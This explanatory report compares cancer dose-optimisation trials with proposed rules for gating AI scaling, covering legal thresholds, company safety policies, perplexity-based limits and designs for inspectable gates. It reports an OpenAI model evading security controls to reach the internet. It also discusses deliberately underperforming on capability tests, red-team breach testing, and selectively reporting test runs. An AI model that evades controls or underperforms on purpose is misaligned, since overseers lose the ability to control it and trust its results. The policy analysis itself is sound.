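Comparing doses takes time because the trial must enrol more patients. A trial that needs 30 more patients and enrols five a month will take six months longer. If the drug targets a rare mutation, the trial might enrol only two a month, and the same comparison would add 15 months. This is why Moscow warned that the FDA's approach may be unsustainable as cancer drugs target ever smaller groups of patients.

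Ratain agrees that time is the main deterrent. In Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA drug dosage optimisation guidelines signal clinical trial reform*, he argues that companies worry less about the cost of another trial than about losing patent time, which could mean a billion dollars in lost revenue. But he draws the opposite lesson from Moscow's. Because delay is so expensive, he thinks companies will not compare doses unless the FDA makes them.

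Supporters of dose optimization have proposed several ways to shorten the delay:

- Start early. Friends of Cancer Research's *Optimizing Dosing in Oncology Drug Development* (2021) recommends that companies discuss dose-finding with the FDA even before they apply to begin human trials.
- Join the trials together. In a seamless phase II/III trial, investigators compare doses first and continue with the chosen one. *Seamless Phase II/III Design* puts the saving at 17% to 27% of patients, but warns that choosing a dose partway through makes such a trial harder to run.
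- Compare doses in a different group. *Dose Finding in Oncology* suggests that a first study in patients with few options left could use one dose, chosen from all the available data and not assumed to be the MTD. A randomised comparison could follow, or run alongside, in patients at an earlier stage of treatment.

The last proposal is attractive for a drug that meets an urgent need, but it brings back some of the old risk because the drug might reach the market before the comparison is finished.

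A large company can run a dose comparison for one drug while its other drugs bring in money, but a company with a single drug may have to raise the funds first. For such a company, an unclear requirement is almost as bad as an expensive one. BioCentury's *Biotechs seek clarity on dose optimization* reports that firms could not tell from the draft whether they had to enlarge the first part of phase I, or whether doing so would spare them the randomised study. Amgen, which can afford the trials, supported the draft.

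### What thirty patients per dose can show

Commenters also asked how a small randomised trial could settle anything. Suppose 30 patients take each of two doses, and the true response rate is 40% on both. The 95% interval for the difference between the observed rates is then about

±1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.4 × 0.6/30) ≈ ±0.25

or 25 percentage points either way. A trial that found no difference at all would still be compatible with a large advantage for either dose. Halving the interval takes four times as many patients, and an interval of ±5 points takes about 740 per dose.

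In the same example, chance alone will give the higher dose at least three more responders than the lower one in about a quarter of trials. A company that favours the higher dose could call that a 10-point advantage.

The FDA answers that these trials only have to inform a judgement, which also draws on side effects, drug levels and everything learned during dose escalation. *Dose Finding in Oncology* gives the example of relating the amount of drug in each patient's blood to the change in tumour size. Investigators can detect such a trend with fewer patients than they would need for a formal test that two doses work equally well.

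Picking the better of two doses also takes fewer patients than proving that it is better. Suppose the true response rates are 40% on the higher dose and 30% on the lower. A trial with about 30 patients per dose has roughly an 80% chance of picking the better one if the team takes the dose with more responders and tosses a coin when they tie. A conventional test would need about 350 patients per dose for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The smaller trial needs fewer patients because the team accepts a one-in-five chance of choosing the wrong dose and has no safeguard against finding a false difference when the doses are equally good.

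Gu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Utility Score Framework for Dose Optimization Studies with Binary Efficacy-Safety Endpoints*, build the choice between benefit and harm into the trial. Doctors first state a trade-off, for example that 10 more responders per 100 patients would justify 20 more with a serious side effect. The ratio r is 10/20, or 0.5. Each patient then gets a score:

| Patient's outcome | Score | With r = 0.5 |
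|---|---|---|
| Response, no side effect | 1 | 1 |
| Response, side effect | 1/(1 + r) | 0.67 |
| No response, no side effect | r/(1 + r) | 0.33 |
| No response, side effect | 0 | 0 |

The team selects the dose with the higher average score, unless it decided in advance that the larger dose must outscore the smaller one by some margin. It picks a sample size that gives a good enough chance of selecting the correct dose.

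For sotorasib, the scores based on response and grade 3 side effects are practically tied, at 0.433 for 960 mg and 0.435 for 240 mg. On these results, 960 mg is the better choice only if one extra responder is worth more than about two extra patients with severe side effects. The response rates are still uncertain, but the scores make the disagreement between Amgen and its critics much easier to see. They would have been even more useful if Amgen and the FDA had agreed on the trade-off before the trial.

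Gu and colleagues also warn that the chosen dose's results in the first trial tend to overstate how well it works, because a dose is often chosen partly by luck. If two doses both have a true response rate of 40% and the team picks whichever did better in 30 patients per dose, the chosen dose's observed rate will average about 45%. If a seamless trial counts those patients again in its final analysis, the analysis has to correct for this bias, or too many useless drugs will be judged effective.

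### Two doses or three?

The FDA asks companies to test at least two doses, and a company with a fixed budget has to decide whether to add a third. With 90 patients, it can put 45 on each of two doses or 30 on each of three. Sun, Ren and Chen, who work at the drug company Merck, compare these options in *Two- vs. Three-Dose Optimization Under Sample Size Constraint* (2026).

The calculation assumes that the response rate rises in a straight line from the low dose to the high one. In small trials like these, the chance of detecting a difference is roughly proportional to the size of the difference times the square root of the number of patients per dose. Dropping the middle dose puts 50% more patients on each of the other two, which multiplies the chance by √1.5. Dropping the low or high dose adds just as many patients to each remaining dose, but halves the difference between them.

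| Doses in the trial, same total number of patients | Chance of detecting a difference, relative to three doses |
|---|---|
| Low, middle and high | 1 |
| Low and high | 1.22 |
| Two neighbouring doses | 0.61 |

A company that drops a dose may drop the best one. Sun and colleagues weigh that risk against the figures in the table and conclude that a company should leave out the middle dose only if it is at least about 63% confident that the middle dose isn't the best. To test just two neighbouring doses, it should be about 78% confident that one of them is the best.

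They also simulated the choice. When the response rate rose steadily with the dose, so that the high dose was best, the three-dose trial picked it 74% of the time and the two-dose trial 51% of the time. Most of that gap comes from the assumption that companies testing two doses would leave out the high dose 40% of the time, making it impossible to choose in those trials. When the two-dose trial always tested the middle and high doses, it picked the high dose 78% of the time, slightly more often than the three-dose trial. The result therefore supports testing three doses only when the team doesn't know which one to drop.

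The simulation also assumes that the low dose hardly works. Its model starts with expected response rates of about 5%, 30% and 40% at the three doses, and gives almost no probability to equal rates at all three. If six of 30 patients respond at each dose, the most probable result under the model is that the middle dose is better than the low one and as good as the high one. A team following the model would choose the middle dose, even though the low dose had done just as well. This makes the model a poor fit for drugs like ibrutinib, whose benefit seemed to level off at a low dose, and such drugs are the main reason for Project Optimus.

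Sun and colleagues regard testing even two doses as a major step forward for oncology, and testing more than two as a lot to ask in practice. As a compromise for teams that doubt the low dose but don't want to drop it without evaluating it, they suggest randomising patients between the middle and high doses and backfilling the low one, which can close early if nobody responds. The backfilled patients may differ from the randomised ones, so this works best when everyone in the trial has the same type of cancer, or tumours with the same marker.

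## What rules decide when AI developers may build more capable models?

Like a phase I team at each dose, AI developers must decide whether it is safe to go on to something stronger. A *scaling gate* is a condition a developer must meet before training, using or releasing a more capable model. Most rules in place in December 2026 are weaker than a scaling gate. Laws in the European Union, California and New York set fixed numbers that determine which developers must test, report and publish, but none requires a developer to get permission before training. The companies largely judge for themselves when to stop. In November 2026, the heads of two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed stricter gates for the whole industry.

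### What the legal thresholds trigger

To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does well on huge amounts of text and other data. Legislators measure the size of that job in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below the one in California and New York.

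| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million a year, for the main duties | $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
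| Who enforces it | The Commission, through its AI Office | The state's attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose a "systemic risk". The developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can decide that a smaller model does. Of the three laws, the EU's comes closest to a gate, because the Commission can restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it. But this power applies to the European market, and a developer could still train the model and use it internally elsewhere.

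California leaves the most important choices to the developer, which writes its own framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do if so. The attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a promise to stop binds the developer only until it changes the framework.

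New York came close to banning the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 included the ban, but legislators and the governor agreed on amendments that removed it and brought the law much closer to California's.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger developers. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover.

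### Tests at fixed multiples of computing power

The companies' first safety policies also used growth in computing power to decide when to test models again. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for new tests each time "effective" computing power had grown fourfold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December of that year, set the factor at two, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for six. Effective computing power takes better methods into account, so using a new method that reaches the same performance with half the operations counts as a doubling.

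These factors lead to different amounts of testing. While effective computing power grows a hundredfold, a developer that tests at every doubling tests six times, one that tests at every fourfold increase tests three times, and one that tests at every sixfold increase tests twice. To allow for the gaps between tests, Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase away from being dangerous, which left some margin over the fourfold interval.

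The multiples triggered tests, and the results could in principle lead to a pause. Under its policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model proved more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

All three companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its factor with a plan to test its most powerful models regularly. That April, OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in favor of testing new frontier models (the most capable ones) before deployment. Anthropic kept the factor of four in its October 2024 revision, but added six months' accumulated improvements as an alternative trigger. Under its February 2026 version, Anthropic relies mainly on risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

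One likely reason is that a multiple of effective computing power works best when progress comes from bigger training runs. By 2025 much of it came from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on tasks and rewarded for success, and from letting models reason for longer before answering. Nobody had an agreed way to convert those gains into effective computing power.

### A threshold met by forecast

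The February 2026 revision also removed Anthropic's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if its own leaders judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

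The policy still contains capability thresholds, including one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. This threshold applies whether Anthropic has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On November 10, 2026, in an amended securities filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

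There is a good case for letting a forecast trigger a rule like this. If AI starts to speed up its own development, a company that waits for clear proof may have several stronger models by the time it gets it. But nobody outside the company can check a forecast properly, and it is hard to tell whether the company has more reason to overstate or understate its progress. Acknowledging a dangerous threshold invites regulation, but a company about to sell shares also has reason to tell investors that its research is getting faster.

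Observed acceleration is also hard to confirm. Anthropic has tracked it by fitting a straight line to its leading models' scores on a combined index of capabilities, which had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, equivalent to five months' progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only 1.0 above it, within the normal range of error. With so few models, it takes time to distinguish a faster trend from one unusually good result.

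METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* five days before the filing. It used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) shortens this to models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which could suggest that AI caused the whole increase. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, but much research consists of deciding which tasks are worth doing.

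METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's filing, because METR found a large speed-up that had already happened, while Anthropic relied on one it expected. Both can be right if Anthropic's threshold requires more than a doubling on well-specified tasks, but readers can't settle the matter from METR's report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up AI research. That may be a sound reason, but the public still has to trust METR's account of evidence that METR can see only if Anthropic grants it access.

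The access made a difference. METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration. Without an outside evaluator, only the company's lower estimate would have been available.

Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop development, because Anthropic no longer promises to pause. There is also no obvious penalty for breaking the policy. California can fine Anthropic for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but that framework is separate from the voluntary policy. Investors could sue over a false statement in a securities filing, but this would only indirectly limit what Anthropic trains.

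### Amodei's waiting period

Less than three weeks after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would slow down somewhat and asked legislators to make the rest of the industry do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

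Under the rules Michael Parekh describes in his newsletter, *AI* (2026), a developer would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, because a model can go wrong or be stolen before customers can use it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. These evaluators would have much the same access as employees, like the examiners whom regulators place inside banks.

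The government could also block a model, even during training, if it reached a set level of capability without the safety and security to match. Amodei earlier considered limiting the computing power that companies could use to make models more capable, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train. It would be a much stronger control than anything in the three laws.

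The speed limit targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model helps to build a better one. Companies have used AI for minor parts of this work for years. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous to let models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding, which may soon be possible. He is looking for a limit between these two cases. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the proposal in full. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would not be allowed to help make future frontier models more capable until a waiting period had passed. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.

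A 75-day wait would usually delay the next model by less than 75 days, because researchers can keep using the older model during the wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building the next model takes 120 days using the older model and 80 days using the new one. During the wait, the team completes 75/120 of the work, or 62.5%. The rest takes 30 days using the new model. The total is 105 days instead of 80, a delay of 25 days. A 14-day wait would cause a delay of about five days.

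The wait has a larger effect when AI speeds up research more. If the new model cut the work from 120 days to 12, the same 75-day wait would raise the total from 12 days to about 80. A wait of 60 to 90 days would limit a company to about four to six rounds a year in which each new model helps to build the next. The rule would therefore do little to slow ordinary progress, but it could greatly slow runaway progress, which Amodei most wants to prevent.

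Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which would allow about 26 such rounds a year. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it may grow longer. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and protect it better against theft. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse.

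Häggström, who thinks AI could well wipe out humanity, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If Anthropic would lose control after six more generations of models, the waits would delay that by 84 days at most, and by less if the company makes progress while it waits. Over six generations, the waits in the proposed law would add up to 12 to 18 months. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, without waiting for competitors to agree.

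Amodei defends the 14-day wait by pointing to competition. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that alone waited 60 to 90 days after every model could lose most of its lead. This is a reasonable argument for a law, but it also means Anthropic probably chose the longest voluntary wait it thought would not leave it too far behind, rather than the wait that safety requires. The 14 days are more useful as a trial of the rule, since Anthropic will have to work out how to keep a new model away from some of its researchers while others use it.

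A law would need a sharper definition than "significantly greater". A company could release its gains in steps, each too small to count, or delay declaring training finished. Enforcers would need to see how the company used its models day to day, which is a good reason to combine the wait with embedded evaluators. Nobody can currently penalise Anthropic for cutting its own wait short.

Some critics doubt that the industry should have such a large part in writing the rules. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while running the leading company. Anthropic's position has also shifted. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden so much state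 law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. About a month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and let states go further. He also held that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both views in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Limits measured by perplexity

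OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed a different kind of rule. They want the leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. These limits would rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

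The companies would need a common measure for this. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity*, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time, and before each token the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

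perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the model scores 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

The measure is attractive partly because predicting text well requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, since the next token may be the answer to a sum or the name of the murderer in a detective story. Scores also improve fairly smoothly as models get larger, whereas an ordinary exam stops distinguishing between the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its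 own scores.

To compare companies fairly, testers would have to test every model on predicting the same text, which none of the models had seen in training. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so testers would need to convert the scores to a common unit, such as uncertainty per character.

Perplexity is also an odd way to express how far AI has surpassed people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people predicted text worse than even fairly small models of that time. Those models were far less capable than people at most useful work, so outperforming people on perplexity is little evidence of outperforming them at anything else. Someone would have to decide separately which score corresponds to which level of ability.

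Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is that a company could reach the agreed perplexity limit and still make its models more capable while their scores barely changed. The first and largest stage of training teaches a model to predict text, which perplexity measures directly. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and carry out long tasks, which can make it far more useful without making it any better at predicting text.

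A test used to enforce a capability limit would also be easier to game than most tests. Companies usually want their models to score high, which takes at least some real ability. Under a capability limit, a company would want its model to look less capable, and doing badly on purpose is much easier. For example, it could exclude the kind of text the testers use from the training data, or submit a version of the model that it had deliberately made worse at prediction.

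Kaplan's objections are strong reasons not to use perplexity alone, but they give less reason to ignore it, because a sudden large improvement could still be a useful warning of a much stronger model. An agreement could combine perplexity with tests of what models can do, though this would cause more argument about which tests to include and how much weight to give each.

The bigger gap in OpenAI's proposal is enforcement. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect the limits, or what would happen to a company that broke them. They do say that a company acting alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its models got around security controls and gained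 unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI was responding to that incident, without any agreed threshold for delaying training.

Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Perplexity doesn't measure that, so even if every company agreed to use perplexity, someone would still have to judge the score at which monitoring begins to fail.

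## What does the oncology record suggest for writing such rules, and where does the comparison fail?

Several people have proposed that governments approve AI models much as the FDA approves drugs. These proposals mostly concern finished products, but a scaling gate is more like a phase I trial, where investigators decide whether to raise the dose another step. The history of the 3+3 and Project Optimus suggests several lessons for designing such gates, though these are inferences from cancer research. Studies of banking and AI regulation support parts of these lessons, but each faces a serious objection.

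### The FDA as a model for AI

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026 (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Earlier that year, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". President Trump's executive order of June 2 instead ruled out mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary review before release, with a window of 30 days rather than the 90 in an earlier draft, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). A month later, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, repeated that there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

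*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed approval scheme that draws on the FDA's history but mainly follows how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. Amodei also chose the FAA as a regulatory model in June 2026, although he compared AI with drugs as well as cars and airplanes.

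*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, focuses on the companies more than the regulator. A drug company depends on ethics boards, safety committees, outside auditors and hospital doctors, many of whom can lose their licence if they ignore a problem. An AI developer does most of this work itself or leaves it undone. The physician estimates that safety and quality account for 50% to 90% of the cost of developing a drug, but only a few per cent of the cost of an AI model. This exaggerates the gap because the drug figure includes failed candidates and trials that also test whether the drug works. Without them, the gap would probably still be large.

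Critics doubt that the FDA's methods would suit AI. Just Security's article points out that scientists can test a drug as a single compound with a known formula, while a model's behaviour changes with further training, what users type and the systems it connects to. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an AI version of the FDA to favour established companies and punish politically unpopular ones. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he still prefers an agency created by law to the White House's informal vetting, because the agency would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

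FINRA, the private body that polices American brokerage firms under government supervision, is a rival model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could soon agree on something similar.

### Do small samples favour simple rules?

A government regulating AI scaling has to decide how specific its requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a speed limit, with principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules are easier to check and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and companies can exploit their gaps. The paper recommends starting with principles and close oversight, then adding rules as knowledge improves. For scaling policies, it advises against setting detailed thresholds yet,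 because experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities.

That advice assumes that regulators can judge a company's safety practices even if they could not have designed them. It also leaves much to the developers, whose incentives Schuett and colleagues don't trust. Since they wrote, Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, which strengthens the case for putting at least a few firm rules in law now.

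Bank regulators have had a similar argument. As Kwak (2012) describes it, one side thinks simple rules are easier to monitor and harder to game, and the other thinks a complicated world needs complicated rules. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, compared a simple and a complex measure of bank safety at about 100 large banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. The simple measure, the leverage ratio, compares a bank's capital with all its assets, counted equally. The complex measure gave riskier assets more weight, often using the bank's own models. Before the crisis, the leverage ratio was on average 1.2 percentage points lower at the banks that later failed. The complex measure did not differ significantly between the two groups.

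Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, the complex measure did better. But Haldane and Madouros also found that complex models need a lot of data. When they fitted a five-indicator model to 100 of these banks, it predicted other banks' failures less accurately than assigning every bank the same risk. When they fitted it to 1,000 banks, it did better than that, but still worse than a single indicator of how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank held.

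Each AI developer has produced only a few generations of models. The cancer trials suggest that having so little data is a good reason to use a statistical model with few adjustable parameters, but a weaker reason to prefer a very simple gate with no statistical model at all. Phase I trials are tiny, yet in most simulations the continual reassessment method (CRM), which is based on such a model, beat the 3+3. The CRM has only one adjustable parameter and uses the fact that toxicity rises with dose. A version with two parameters could get stuck at the lowest dose after a single bad result.

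### A checkable rule can measure the wrong thing

Anyone can check whether investigators followed the 3+3 rule, because it only involves counts of up to six patients at each dose. But the rule is designed to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), which turned out to be the wrong target for many newer drugs.

The computing thresholds in AI laws have a similar weakness. They are based on the operations used to train a model, but developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that using ten times as much computing power on the answer can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much in training. With that increase, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of California's threshold, might perform like one trained with 1.5 to 5 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.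 The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

The best defence of the thresholds is that they only have to select the models that need a proper risk assessment, not measure danger themselves. Schuett and colleagues describe them as a first filter, which can be very rough if it errs on the side of including too many models. Replacing the thresholds with a more direct measure of danger could also leave nothing to enforce. The FDA's 2024 guidance, for example, asks companies to study many better indicators of a good dose than the MTD, but sets no threshold for any of them.

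Some tests have results that can be checked and measure something close to the actual danger. Just Security's article gives the example of cyberattacks, where a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't. The June executive order directs federal agencies to build a benchmark of this kind. Such a test is a better basis for a gate than the number of training operations, but regulating only cyberattacks because they are easy to test would be a mistake. Biological weapons could do more harm, and tests for them are less settled. The federal benchmark will also be classified, so the public won't be able to check the results.

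### Publishing the decisions in advance

BOIN reduced a statistical design to a short table. The FDA publicly accepted BOIN in 2021, and its use then grew quickly. The lesson for AI would be to turn a good method into a list of decisions that anyone can read, and to have a regulator endorse it.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because free software also helped BOIN spread. The table probably mattered more than the endorsement, because trial units had also readily adopted Simon's two-stage design, whose limits they could look up.

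American AI policy has gone in the opposite direction. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the administration plans to show its vetting framework only to participating companies. In June, the government put two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls that effectively took them off the market. Londoño complains that nobody outside knows what made the models too dangerous to release, or what would have made them safe enough. Companies' proposals can be vague on the same points. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an OpenAI plan for federal law described how it would override state laws in much more detail than it described the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models.

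The strongest argument for secrecy is that developers can game a published test. Publishing a trial protocol doesn't change how a tumour behaves, but a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing the decision rule and keeping the questions secret, as examiners do when they announce the pass mark before an exam. A developer whose models are tested repeatedly will still learn something about the questions, so regulators would have to keep writing new ones.

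### One gate, written three ways

Suppose a law allows a developer to train a more capable model only if its current model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. Independent teams, each with a fixed budget, try to get such help from the model. A successful attempt is a breach, and legislators want to halt scaling if the true breach rate is 6% or more. All the numbers here are invented.

The first version is a counting rule modelled on the 3+3. Fifty teams try. If there are no breaches, the developer may train the next model. If there is one, fifty more teams try, and the developer may go ahead only if none of them succeeds. With two or more breaches in total, the developer has to improve the safeguards first. If the true breach rate is p, then

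P(go ahead) = (1−p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1−p)⁹⁹

In the second version, the developer forecasts the next model's breach rate by fitting a curve to the rates of its past models. Suppose the last three models had rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, each measured in 200 attempts. If the rate keeps doubling, the next model will reach 8% and the developer has to wait. A straight line fitted to the same three results predicts 5.3%, and training can begin. The measurements are too imprecise to show which curve is right, since the third model's eight breaches in 200 attempts are compatible with true rates from about 2% to 8%. Whoever chooses the curve therefore decides whether training can begin. Haldane and Madouros describe a similar problem in banking, where the international rules became "self-calibrating" once regulators accepted banks' own models.

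The third version is a table that a statistician works out before any testing. Each entry is the total number of breaches so far.

| Attempts so far | Train the next model | Test 50 more times | Stop and improve safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1–2 | 3 or more |
| 100 | 1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| 150 | 2–3 | – | 4 or more |

The table blocks fewer safe models than the counting rule and is almost as strict with dangerous ones:

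| True breach rate | Chance of going ahead under the counting rule | Chance under the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 94% |
| 2% | 50% | 70% |
| 6% | 5% | 6% |

The improvement comes from allowing more tests after a doubtful result, as BOIN does after two toxicities in six patients.

An outside inspector could verify different things in each version:

| | Counting rule | Forecast | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
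| Were the breaches counted correctly? | Yes, from the current model's test logs | Yes, but only with logs for every past model | Yes, from the current model's test logs |
| Does the decision follow from the results? | Yes, by hand | Only with the data, the software and the chosen curve | Yes, by looking up one row |
| Are the chances of a wrong decision known in advance? | Yes, from a short calculation | Only if the assumed curve is right | Yes, from a longer calculation |
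| Will the next model be safe? | No evidence beyond the current model | A prediction that can be checked after training | No evidence beyond the current model |

The forecast is the hardest version to check, but it is the only one that directly concerns the next model. A sensible law might base the decision on the table and also require the developer to publish a forecast, so that everyone can later see how accurate its forecasts are.

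Under any of the three versions, the inspector can't tell whether the teams tried hard enough or whether the developer hid earlier tests. Under the counting rule, a model with a true breach rate of 6% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer secretly runs the whole procedure three times and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 15%. Drug trials have public registries that make this kind of selection easier to spot, but according to the physician's comparison, AI has no standard equivalent.

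A 6% limit would also be far too lax for a catastrophic danger. If n attempts produce no breaches, the true breach rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, an approximation called the rule of three. Showing that fewer than one well-funded group in 1,000 could succeed would therefore take about 3,000 attempts without a breach. The physician puts the cost at $1 million per attempt, or $3 billion in all. Tests with amateurs are much cheaper. In one online game, people have spent more than a million sessions trying to trick a chatbot.

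### Evidence or the power to refuse?

After three decades of evidence for model-based designs, about three-quarters of published trials still used the 3+3. Plans to compare doses became more common within about four years of the start of Project Optimus. This suggests that AI developers will adopt a better safety method faster if a regulator can refuse them something than if researchers only prove that the method works. Just Security's article makes a related argument about the White House's voluntary framework, which cannot compel developers to take part.

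The cancer record also contains good evidence against this lesson. The FDA had the power to refuse drugs throughout the years when, in Ratain's view, it was lenient with oncology. AstraZeneca, Roche and Boehringer Ingelheim dropped the 3+3 without being ordered to, because they expected poor doses to cause them problems in later trials. GSK won approval for belantamab at a dose the agency had questioned for years. A regulator's formal power seems to matter less than whether companies expect the regulator to use it.

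An AI regulator would also have less leverage than the FDA when it withholds approval. A drug earns almost nothing until the FDA allows its sale, but a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, including work on the next model. *Certified Safe* lists such unauthorised internal use among the main challenges for an approval scheme, which is one reason to require permission before training.

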